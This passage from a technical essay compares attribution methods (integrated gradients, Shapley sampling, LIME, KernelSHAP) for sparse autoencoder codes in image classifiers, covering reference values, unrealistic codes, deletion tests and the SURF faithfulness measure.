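Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, but it violates the other two conditions, symmetry and monotonicity. Take the function $z_1^2 z_2$ at the code $(1, 1)$, with a zero reference. The output is 1 with both dimensions on and 0 otherwise, so by symmetry each should get 1/2. Integrated gradients gives the first dimension 2/3 and the second 1/3. The function $z_1 z_2$ has the same output whenever each entry is either 0 or 1, so by monotonicity the first dimension should get the same score for both functions. Integrated gradients gives it 1/2 for $z_1 z_2$ instead of 2/3, because the method also depends on the output at partial strengths along the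 path. It does satisfy the weaker symmetry condition from the previous section, which covers only dimensions that are interchangeable at partial strengths too. Whether these violations count against integrated gradients depends on whether we think behaviour at partial strengths should matter.

The theorems also do not specify $v$. Sarpong and Commey note that the choice of $v$ often influences Shapley-based attributions more than any other modelling decision. Here $v$ uses a single reference code, but it could instead average the output over reference codes drawn from a dataset. Each choice of $v$ has its own unique Shapley values.

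A dimension can have a positive Shapley value even if the classifier doesn't need it. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) point out in *MinShap* that contributing to smaller subsets can give a feature a positive score even if it has no effect once all the others are present. They propose replacing the average with the smallest marginal contribution, so the wheels and the struts would both score zero again. They apply the idea to SAE codes in theory, but their proof assumes that a dimension with no effect on a small subset still has none when that subset is enlarged. Dimensions that have an effect only in combination break this assumption.

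The simplest way to find out what happens when a particular dimension disappears is to remove it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods like SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network responds to changes near a given input. They also argue that running the model many times can work better once the task is clearly defined. This supports perturbing the code, but it supports targeted ablations more than Shapley values.

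### Shapley sampling

With 149 dimensions there are about $7 \times 10^{44}$ subsets, so computing exact Shapley values is out of the question. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* recommends its exact version only for fewer than seven features. Shapley sampling instead uses a small number of random orders:

1. Put the $n$ dimensions in a random order and start with all of them at their reference values.
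2. Switch the first dimension to its actual value, run the downstream network and record the change in the output.
3. Leave that dimension on and do the same with the next one, until all of them are on.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each dimension's recorded changes.

The result is unbiased, as *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) notes, which means that the estimates are right on average and any error comes from chance. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of dimension $i$'s contribution from one order to another, the standard error after $r$ independent orders is

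$$\text{SE}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{r}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. If a dimension's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, Captum's default of 25 orders would give a standard error of 0.1 logits, which is as large as the average effect of 0.098 logits that Sharma measured when zeroing a dimension everywhere. Reducing the error to 0.01 logits would take 2,500 orders. We don't know $\sigma_i$ in advance, but we can estimate it from the recorded changes and give every score an error bar.

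The size of $\sigma_i$ depends on how much the dimensions interact. If the downstream network is linear, a dimension contributes the same amount wherever it comes in the order, so $\sigma_i$ is zero and one order gives the exact answer. With strong interactions, the contributions vary a lot from one order to another and the estimates are noisy.

Shapley sampling estimates satisfy completeness even after a single order, because the changes along the way add up to the total change. So unlike with integrated gradients, we can't use the sum to check whether we have done enough runs.

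### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple model that people can read. For images, LIME usually switches patches of similar pixels on and off, but we can switch the dimensions of an SAE code on and off instead.

LIME generates many random masks. A mask $s$ has one entry per dimension, with $s_i = 1$ if dimension $i$ keeps its actual value and $s_i = 0$ if it takes its reference value. After running the downstream network on each masked code $z_s$, LIME fits a linear model to the outputs by choosing the weights that minimise

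$$\sum_s \pi(s)\Big(F(z_s) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i s_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is dimension $i$'s score. The function $\pi$, called the kernel, gives masked codes more influence the closer they are to the original. The last term is a lasso penalty, a common form of regularisation that pushes small scores to zero. LIME's scores depend on the kernel, the penalty and the number of masks, none of which can be chosen from theory alone.

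By default, Captum switches each feature on or off with equal probability. With 149 active dimensions, nearly every mask then switches off between 56 and 93 of them, so no masked code is very close to the original. A narrow kernel gives most of the weight to the few closest masks, which makes the scores unstable. A wide kernel uses all the masks, but the linear model then describes the network's behaviour on half-empty codes more than near the image.

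Experiments on tabular data, where LIME's features are columns, show the same trade-off. *OptiLIME* (2020) found that widening the kernel made explanations more stable but less accurate locally. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) showed that changing the width can flip the sign of a score, so that a feature that appeared to support a prediction now appears to oppose it. The paper recommends a wide kernel.

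Captum's default kernel is already wide for a sparse code. It uses the cosine distance between the original and masked codes, with a width of 1. A mask that keeps half of a code's squared length gives a distance of only about 0.29, so typical masks get almost the same weight.

When all the masks have equal weight, there is no penalty, and there are enough masks, LIME's score for a dimension is the average output with the dimension on minus the average output with it off. This is also an average of marginal contributions, but it gives every subset equal weight, whereas Shapley values give every subset size equal weight. Since most subsets contain about half of the dimensions, LIME's score mostly reflects what a dimension does when about half of the others are missing. The scores need not sum to $F(z) - F(z')$.

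Captum's default is scikit-learn's lasso with a penalty strength of 0.01. If the masks have equal weight and each mask entry is on half the time, then with enough masks the penalty moves every score 0.04 towards zero, and scores within 0.04 of zero become exactly zero. The same penalty can therefore shrink the scores for one output and erase those for another, depending on their scale. An effect of 0.098 on a logit would shrink to about 0.058, while an effect of 0.001 on a probability would become zero.

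Adding masks doesn't remove this effect, because scikit-learn averages the squared error over the samples before adding the penalty. In the version of LIME that *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) studies, by contrast, regularisation becomes negligible with many samples and a wide kernel, but may matter otherwise.

The scores change from one random set of masks to the next, and as with Shapley sampling, this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of masks. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME with five random seeds on the same photographs and got noticeably different heatmaps. These heatmaps score image regions, but the same noise affects scores for code dimensions.

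### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, but Lundberg and Lee worked out which kernel makes its weights equal to the Shapley values. There is no penalty, and a mask with $k$ of the $n$ dimensions switched on has the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

This is infinite for $k = 0$ and $k = n$, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly at the reference code and at the image's own code. The scores must therefore satisfy

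$$w_0 = F(z'), \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = F(z) - F(z')$$

The case of two dimensions shows why the regression gives Shapley values. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the changes in the output when we add each dimension alone to the reference code, and let $\Delta$ be the change when we add both. The two masks with one dimension on have equal weight, so the regression minimises $(a_1 - \phi_1)^2 + (a_2 - \phi_2)^2$ while keeping $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = \Delta$. The solution is

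$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a_1 + (\Delta - a_2)\big]$$

Here $a_1$ is what dimension 1 contributes when it comes first, and $\Delta - a_2$ is what it contributes when it comes after dimension 2. Their average is the Shapley value.

With more dimensions, the kernel gives the most weight to masks with nearly everything off or nearly everything on. Captum's *KernelShap* applies this weighting when it samples masks. It draws $k$ with a probability proportional to $1/(k(n-k))$, picks a random mask of that size, and gives all sampled masks equal weight in the regression. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) derives the equivalence between sampling from the kernel and weighting by it. For 149 dimensions, about 9% of the sampled masks have a single dimension on and another 9% have a single dimension off, whereas LIME's coin flips would almost never produce either.

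Software cannot use infinite weights. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting. Captum includes the all-on and all-off masks in every sample and gives each a weight of 1,000,000. Either way, the sum is exactly or very nearly right however few masks we use, so checking it is no more useful than it is for Shapley sampling.

The advantage over sampling orders is that every mask provides information about all the dimensions at once. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two approaches on two decision trees, one using all 10 of its features and the other only 3 of 100. A penalised version of the regression gave much more accurate Shapley values on both, although sampling orders worked well for small or nearly linear models. Decision trees respond to their inputs in sudden jumps, so the result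 may not hold for the downstream part of an image classifier.

### Keeping only the active dimensions

With a reference value of zero, perturbation methods need to vary only the nonzero dimensions of the code, rather than all 49,152, which would be infeasible. Switching off a dimension that is already zero has no effect, so its ablation score and Shapley value are both exactly zero.

We can also leave inactive dimensions out of the calculation without changing the scores of the active ones. Deleting the inactive dimensions from a random order of all 49,152 leaves a random order of the active ones, each with the same contribution as before. A typical position in PatchSAE has about 149 active dimensions, so this reduces the number of dimensions by a factor of about 330. When we switch a dimension at all patches together, we need to include every dimension that is active anywhere in the image,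 which may be many more than 149.

With a reference other than zero, such as the dataset mean, inactive dimensions can also have nonzero scores, so the general rule is to include every dimension whose value differs from its reference. Dropping weakly active dimensions, such as those below the 0.2 threshold that Lim and colleagues used, is an approximation, because a weakly active dimension could still have a large effect.

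If we include the inactive dimensions, ablation and Shapley sampling still score them zero and only waste computation. LIME and KernelSHAP can give badly wrong answers, because the regression also fits coefficients to the mask columns that had no effect. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) showed, for tabular data, that LIME's scores for features the model ignores come close to zero when there are many samples, but this isn't guaranteed with few samples.

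Captum treats every number as a separate feature unless the user groups them. Running its LIME on a full PatchSAE vector would mean fitting 49,153 unknowns to 25 masks. Each of the 49,003 inactive dimensions would be switched on and off at random across the masks, and several of these patterns would correlate above 0.7 with the output by chance. The lasso would tend to choose these dimensions over active ones that each have a small but real effect.

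KernelSHAP fails differently when it has more scores to estimate than samples. Infinitely many sets of scores then fit the outputs perfectly, and standard least-squares software returns the set with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the total almost evenly over all the dimensions. The scores would still add up correctly, but the 149 active dimensions would together get well under 1% of the credit when they should get all of it.

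Captum warns users when there are more than 10,000 features and suggests grouping them. For a sparse code, we can give each active dimension its own group and put all the inactive ones in one final group. The true score of this final group is zero, so its estimated score is a rough measure of the noise in the other groups' scores.

Even with only the active dimensions, some libraries' default settings are too low:

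| Method | Library | Default sample | With 149 active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Captum | 25 masks | Too few for 150 unknowns |
| KernelSHAP | Captum | 25 masks, including all-on and all-off | Too few for 150 unknowns |
| KernelSHAP | Xplique, from DEEL-AI | 800 masks | More than 5 masks per unknown |
| KernelSHAP | SHAP | $2n + 2{,}048$ masks | 2,346 masks |
| Shapley sampling | Captum | 25 orders | Standard error of $\sigma_i/5$ |

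Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP library's KernelSHAP has by default selected only the top ten features, so at most ten of the 149 active dimensions can get a nonzero score. The scores must still sum to the full change in the output, so these ten are also assigned the credit due to the rest. Anyone who wants a score for every active dimension has to raise the limit.

### Checking the linear model

LIME and KernelSHAP both approximate the network with a linear model that has one weight per dimension. We can test this approximation by fitting the linear model to some of the masks and measuring how well it predicts the network's outputs for the remaining masks.

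In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well a linear model predicts the effect of switching off SAE dimensions in three language models. For each prompt, they switched off random subsets of the 16 most active dimensions, keeping the other dimensions and the reconstruction error fixed. They fitted the linear model to 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs averaged 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of dimensions raised the average to 0.996.

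The linear model did much worse when Ma and colleagues added 16 SAE directions to Llama-3.1 8B to steer its answers to exam questions. The rank correlation was only 0.587, rising to 0.779 with pairwise terms. One number per dimension therefore summarized the effects well when they removed things the language model had already computed, but poorly when they added directions to steer it. Attribution is closer to removal, but these experiments used language models, and removing 16 dimensions is a smaller change than removing all of them.

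Fitting pair terms also takes much more computation as the number of dimensions grows, because the model has 137 unknowns for 16 dimensions but 11,176 for 149. A practical compromise is to include pairs for only a few dimensions. Ma and colleagues chose the most active ones, but for attribution it may be better to shortlist dimensions by input-times-gradient.

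## The case for doubting both families: reference values, unrealistic codes and weak tests

Critics of both gradient and perturbation methods argue that the choice between them matters less than which value represents an absent dimension and how the scores are tested. Changing the reference value can reverse a ranking under the same method, and a poor test can then favour the wrong ranking.

### Zero, the mean or a resampled value

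Saliency is the only one of the seven methods that doesn't use a reference value. The others usually use zero, the dimension's mean over a dataset, or values drawn from other images.

The effect of this choice is easiest to see when only a linear layer follows the SAE. If $r_i$ is the reference value, moving dimension $i$ from its actual value to $r_i$ lowers the logit by

$$\phi_i = (z_i - r_i)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

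Here are some made-up numbers for a photograph of a seaplane, where the output is the logit for "seaplane":

| Dimension | Value in this image | Dataset mean | Effect per unit | Score with zero reference | Score with mean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuselage | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Floats | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Landing gear | 0 | 1.5 | −2 | 0 | 3.0 |

The mean reference reverses the ranking. The landing-gear dimension is inactive but gets the highest score, because the average plane in the dataset has visible landing gear, which counts against "seaplane", and this plane has none.

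Both rankings are valid. A zero reference measures what a dimension adds by being active, while a mean reference measures the effect of what is unusual about the image. The lack of wheels is a good reason to call a plane a seaplane, and a zero reference can't show that. But a mean reference also scores inactive dimensions, so it loses the short explanations that are the main benefit of a sparse code.

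When an SAE encodes each position separately, mean ablation also adds the dimension to positions where it was inactive. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes mean ablation in language models as adding $(r_{p,i} - z_{p,i})\,d_i$ to the activation at each position $p$, which equals $r_{p,i}\,d_i$ where the dimension is inactive. If a plane's landing gear is visible in 5 of 49 positions, mean ablation therefore reduces it to a faint trace in those 5 positions and adds the same faint trace to the other 44.

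Resampling replaces the dimension's value with its value in a randomly chosen image and averages the output over many draws. This gives the same score as the mean reference if the downstream network is linear, but the scores can differ if it isn't. Suppose a dimension has a value of 10 in 2% of images and zero in the rest. Its mean is 0.2, a value it never takes, whereas resampling uses zero 98% of the time. For rare dimensions, resampling is therefore usually close to zero ablation, but it needs many more runs.

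When Sharma removed regions of aircraft photographs, he blurred them instead of filling them with a constant colour, which can introduce sharp artificial edges. This compromise has no obvious equivalent for sparse autoencoder codes.

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite results. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the output of one attention head cut the activity of an SAE dimension by 57%, while replacing that output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. Someone who tried only zero ablation would have concluded that the head drives the dimension. This is a single case, though, and the ablated part was a head, not a code dimension.

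Bilodeau and colleagues found that the reference value also matters for integrated gradients. On tabular data, they compared two references, each feature's mean and its minimum, which would normally be zero in a non-negative code. The minimum generally worked better for predicting how a model responds to small changes in a feature, but the scores were often close to random guessing with either reference. They add that nobody can tell in advance which reference is right without detailed knowledge of the data and the model.

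### Codes that no image produces

Setting a dimension to zero subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the activation, and there may be no image that produces the new activation. The downstream network was trained on activations from real images, so its output on other activations may be weak evidence of how it classifies images.

Suppose one dimension represents wheels and another represents tyres, and they have equal values in every image. Let the output be

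$$F(z) = z_1 + c\,(z_1 - z_2)$$

The second term is zero for every real image, so $c$ has no effect on those predictions. But at the code $(1, 1)$ with a zero reference, feature ablation, input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values all give the wheels $1 + c$ and the tyres $-c$. If $c = 5$, the scores are 6 and −5, so both the gradient and perturbation methods score tyres as counting heavily against the class, an effect that appears in no real image.

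Guo and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If an edit moves the activation in a direction along which the observed activations never vary, functions that fit all the observed outputs equally well can give the edit an effect of any size and either sign. In their tests on four language models, nearly all of a typical edit along a decoder direction lay outside the variation they had observed. But they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, which may explain much of this result.

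We can find $c$ by running the actual network, and its value would matter if the classifier were ever given an image of wheels without tyres. But the split between 6 and −5 doesn't help explain why the classifier labelled this photograph as it did. Treating wheels and tyres as one group gives a score of 1, whatever the value of $c$.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley methods change many dimensions at once, which moves them further from the image's own code than feature ablation does, so unrealistic codes should affect them more. Saliency and input-times-gradient stay at the image's own code, but even they may use slopes in directions that real activations never take.

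The best argument for zero as a reference value is that a typical dimension is already zero for most images. Setting every dimension to zero is also partly defensible, because the code then decodes to the offset $b$. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that $b$ is usually the geometric median of the training data, which is a central point. The downstream network therefore receives a fairly average activation, though an average over planes and cats may not resemble the activation for any one image.

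This defence is weaker for dimensions that tend to be active together. Suppose a wheel dimension and a tyre dimension are each active in 10% of images. If they were independent, the tyre dimension would be zero in 90% of the images where the wheel dimension is active, so setting it to zero would produce a common combination. If it is zero in only 1% of those images, setting it to zero produces a rare combination, even though zero is still its usual value overall.

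Before trusting a dimension's high score, we can check for this by looking for images in which the dimension is inactive while those that usually accompany it are active. If there are hardly any such images, it is safer to score these dimensions as a group.

### What deletion tests measure

If different reference values give different rankings, we need a way to decide which is better. The most common way is a deletion test, which removes dimensions in order of score and records how fast the output falls. A faster fall is supposed to mean a more faithful ranking.

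Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026) that these tests are unreliable. They study methods, including SAEs, that explain image classifiers using learned concepts. Earlier papers deleted concepts by painting pixels grey, masking regions or filling them with plausible content, zeroing weights, or zeroing the concepts' values, but did not check whether these tests agreed.

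Kumar and Ahuja object that common reference values don't reliably remove a concept completely while leaving the others unchanged. Averaging over realistic values would be more accurate but require a lot of computation. They also object that deletion can create unrealistic activations, for which a highly non-linear network's output may be meaningless. They cite earlier work that altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on features it shouldn't have used.

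An attribution method can score well on a deletion test because it shares the test's two problems. If the test zeroes one dimension at a time, feature ablation with a zero reference always picks the best first deletion, because by definition it gives the top score to the dimension whose removal lowers the output most. The same ranking might do worse if the test replaced each dimension with its mean instead.

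Deletion is less controversial when the aim is to study how a network behaves under intervention. In the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja accept the masking experiments on PatchSAE because Lim and colleagues used the SAE to analyse the model, not to explain individual predictions.

### A linear test of faithfulness

Kumar and Ahuja propose an alternative called Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF, which doesn't delete anything. It tests whether the explanation alone is enough to work out the classifier's outputs. An explanation gives each concept $k$ a value $z_{c,k}$ for the image and an importance $\alpha_{c,k}$ for class $c$. SURF estimates the class's logit as

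$$\hat y_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, z_{c,k}$$

The formula is linear because a person reading the explanation has to combine the concepts in their head. A more complicated formula could predict the outputs better, but the explanation would be no easier to follow. SURF then compares the estimates with the real outputs for all classes, using the average absolute error in the logits and the error in the probabilities:

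$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - \hat p_c|$$

The probability error is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

For an SAE just before a linear layer, we could use $w_c \cdot d_k$ as the importances. Apart from constant offsets, the error in each logit would then be $w_c \cdot e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error, so SURF would measure how much class evidence the SAE had lost. A deletion test on $F_e$ would not detect this loss, because $F_e$ adds the error back.

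To test SURF itself, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the 101 object classes in the Caltech-101 dataset. The perfect explanation has one concept per class, which points in the direction of that class's final-layer weights and has the length of the weight vector as its importance. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. They also ran this check on the measures that came with two earlier concept methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. The table shows the probability error, with the share of images for which the explanation gave the same top class as the classifier in brackets:

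| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |

ICE's measure doesn't detect random importances because it never uses them. It rebuilds the activation from the concepts and runs the real final layer on the result. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small network to rebuild the activation, and gives the completely random explanation the best score.

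SURF is the only one of the three that passes, but the check favours it because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF's formula assumes, which guarantees an error of zero. Kumar and Ahuja left out deletion tests, which they had already rejected, so we don't know how those would have done. The most useful result may be that random importances still gave the right top class 97.5% of the time. A test based only on the top class can therefore miss importances that are badly wrong.

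Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven concept methods, with five concepts per class. Among the other methods, the ones with the lowest logit errors were MCD and its successor HU-MCD, which represent a concept by several directions instead of one. The results for object classification were:

| Classifier | Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
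| ResNet-50 | HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| InceptionV3 | SAE | 0.35 | 0.226 | 72.0% |
| InceptionV3 | MCD | 2.76 | 0.327 | 89.1% |
| VGG11 | SAE | 0.47 | 0.567 | 62.4% |
| VGG11 | MCD | 1.95 | 0.738 | 83.3% |

The SAE had the smallest logit and probability errors on all three classifiers. Kumar and Ahuja still don't consider it faithful, since even its best probability error, 0.195, means about a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes. On InceptionV3 and VGG11, the SAE also got the top class wrong much more often than MCD.

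The SAE did not have the smallest error on every task. On a MobileNetV2 that predicts facial attributes, its error was 3.16, compared with 2.83 for MCD. On a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the SAE's reconstruction was off by 3.67 years on average, which is large for a model whose own estimates are off by 5.14 years.

These SAEs were unusually small. The one for object classification had 505 dimensions, with 5 active at a time, to match the other methods. PatchSAE has far more dimensions. A larger SAE might do much better, but Kumar and Ahuja found that adding concepts helped only at first, after which the SAE's error went up and down.

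SURF also works only for the final layer. In earlier layers, concepts affect the output non-linearly, so a linear formula can fail even if the explanation is good. We also cannot use the benchmark to determine whether gradient or perturbation scores are better for the same SAE, because each of the seven methods has its own concepts as well as its own way of scoring them.

### What complete scores cannot tell us

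The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each dimension, a dimension's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley sampling meet both conditions, as does KernelSHAP with enough masks. Saliency, input-times-gradient, feature ablation and LIME are not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

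The theorem is about small changes. Suppose we want to use a dimension's score to decide whether the output would rise or fall if the dimension became slightly more active. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The reference value is outside the small range of values we are asking about.
- The model comes from a class of functions flexible enough to behave one way inside this range and another way outside it, as neural networks can.

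Under these assumptions, no rule based on the scores can beat random guessing in the worst case. If a rule correctly identifies a falling output at least 80% of the time, then for some models with a rising output it is right at most 20% of the time. We could do as well by ignoring the scores and randomly answering "falling" 80% of the time.

For example, suppose there is only one dimension, with $z_i = 5$ and a reference of zero, and the output at 5 is 2 and rising with $z_i$. Completeness requires a score of 2 if the output at zero is 0, but −2 if it is 4, even though the behaviour near 5 is the same. Any behaviour near 5 is therefore compatible with any score, depending on the output at zero.

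Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the derivative avoids this problem and always gives the right answer for small enough changes. The theorem doesn't cover feature ablation, but ablation also fails in this example because its score is also $F(5) - F(0)$.

Complete scores may still be useful despite the theorem. It doesn't apply when we ask what happens if a dimension is turned off completely, because the reference value is then part of the range we are asking about. It also doesn't apply to an SAE just before a linear layer, where $F$ is too simple to satisfy the second assumption. And because the theorem is a worst-case result, the scores may still be informative for the networks that training produces.

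Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well attribution scores predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on the three image datasets every method was comparable to guessing. However, the features in the image tests were single pixels, and a code dimension can affect the activation far more than a pixel can, so we can't infer from these experiments how well the scores would work for SAE codes.

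### Does a dimension mean what its label says?

Even a correct attribution can mislead a reader who labels a dimension by where it is most active, as in the earlier example of the "Despair" dimension.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether such labels still apply when the image changes. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 dimensions on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched each human-annotated concept to the dimensions whose activity best predicted it. A dimension that represents a concept should switch on when the concept appears and off when it disappears. To test this, they used an image generator to make 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differed in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one picture lacked an object.

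Larger SAEs often matched the annotations better but responded worse to the edits, so a larger code can look more interpretable while its dimensions become less reliable. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, the match improved up to 2,048 dimensions, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The problem was milder for DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs often kept improving with size.

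One failure involved the dimension that best matched "sports ball" in a TopK SAE with 2,048 dimensions. The four images that activated it most were all about tennis, and one had no visible ball. If an attribution method gave this dimension a high score for the class "tennis racket", the score might be correct, but someone who trusted the "sports ball" label would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on a ball.

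Klotz and colleagues estimate that up to about 10% of the bird picture pairs they didn't check by hand contain faulty edits, so the test is imperfect. However, their scores clearly separated trained SAEs from untrained ones, which several popular interpretability measures did not. One of those measures scored an untrained SAE higher than the trained ones.

Chiaburu and colleagues also found that measures of interpretability disagree. They trained 27 SAEs, using three types of SAE, three image models and three datasets. To score a dimension, they gave a language model captions of image patches and the dimension's activity in each patch, and asked it to describe the concept. The language model then used its description to predict the dimension's activity in new images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every SAE captured at least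 89% of the variance in the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even if its dimensions are hard to describe.

This score did not correlate strongly with any of the standard measures. Poor captions may explain some of the low correlations, since they can leave out the visual detail that a dimension responds to. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's results on 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

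The most direct way to check a label that matters to an explanation is to edit the image. In the tennis example, we could remove the ball and see whether the dimension stops activating. If it still activates, the label is wrong, even if the attribution is accurate.

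## When the methods agree and when they differ: linear and non-linear computation after the code

Two attribution methods can rank the same dimensions very differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Different reference values explain some disagreements like this, but others remain when every method uses zero. These depend mainly on how close the downstream network is to linear. If it is exactly linear and the reference is zero, every method except saliency gives the same scores, apart from differences caused by LIME's penalty or too few samples.

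### Three small examples

Three made-up functions show when the methods agree and when they differ. Each function outputs 0 when all the dimensions are 0, so complete scores add up to the output.

- **Linear:** $F = z_1 - 0.5z_2 + 3z_3$ at the code $(2, 1, 0)$, where the output is 1.5.
- **Threshold:** $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$, where the output is 2. The evidence counts only once it adds up to more than 1.
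- **Saturation:** $F = \min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. Either dimension would be enough by itself, like the wheels and struts in the landing-gear example.

| Method | Linear | Threshold | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | (1, 0.5, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Input-times-gradient | (2, −0.5, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Feature ablation | (2, −0.5, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
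| Integrated gradients | (2, −0.5, 0) | (4/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| LIME, no penalty, equal mask weights | (2, −0.5, 0) | (3/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| KernelSHAP, all masks | (2, −0.5, 0) | (3/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Shapley sampling, all orders | (2, −0.5, 0) | (3/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

In the linear example, saliency gives its top score to the only inactive dimension. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the money put in and one that returns 10 times. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare these rates, which are what saliency measures. But if the investor put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first produced \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000.

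LIME matches the other methods here only if it has no penalty. The version in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) has a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared scores. With many equally weighted random masks, this penalty shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change and small scores don't become exactly zero, as they do with the lasso.

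In the threshold example, input-times-gradient and feature ablation each give scores that add up to 3, although the output is only 2. Removing the first dimension lowers the output by 2 and removing the second lowers it by 1, but removing both can't lower it by more than 2. Each score leaves out the threshold of 1, which the two dimensions together must exceed.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both subtract this missing unit, but they divide it differently. On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$, the sum of the two dimensions passes 1 a third of the way along. The derivatives are 0 before that point and 1 after it, so each dimension gets two thirds of its value. Integrated gradients therefore divides the missing unit between the dimensions in proportion to their size. Shapley values subtract half a unit from each, because the dimension added first loses the whole unit and each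 dimension comes first in half of the orderings.

The saturation example has essentially the same form as one that *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses to criticise both gradients and single-input perturbations. Saliency, input-times-gradient and feature ablation all give both dimensions a score of zero, because the output is locally flat and either dimension alone is enough to keep it at the same value.

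The methods group here by which codes they examine, not by whether they use gradients or perturbations. Input-times-gradient, which needs a derivative, agrees with feature ablation, which doesn't. Both examine only the present code or the removal of one dimension from it. Integrated gradients is closer to the Shapley methods because they all average over many codes, including ones where most of the evidence is missing. LIME with equal mask weights gives the Shapley values in these examples, but as its kernel gets narrower, its scores move towards those of feature ablation.

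### The same derivative, averaged over different codes

There is a common formula behind these results. Ancona and colleagues point out that a feature ablation score with a zero reference equals the value of the dimension times an average derivative:

$$F(z) - F(z_{-i}) = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}\big(z_1, \dots, \alpha z_i, \dots, z_n\big)\, d\alpha$$

Each marginal contribution in a Shapley value has the same form, except that some of the other dimensions are off. Apart from saliency, we can therefore write the main scores as $z_i$ times an average of $\partial F / \partial z_i$, with the average taken over different codes:

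- Input-times-gradient uses only the image's own code.
- Feature ablation uses codes in which dimension $i$ grows from zero to its actual value while the others stay at theirs.
- Integrated gradients uses codes in which all the dimensions grow together.
- Shapley values use codes in which dimension $i$ grows while the others are each fully on or fully off, averaged over the possible combinations.

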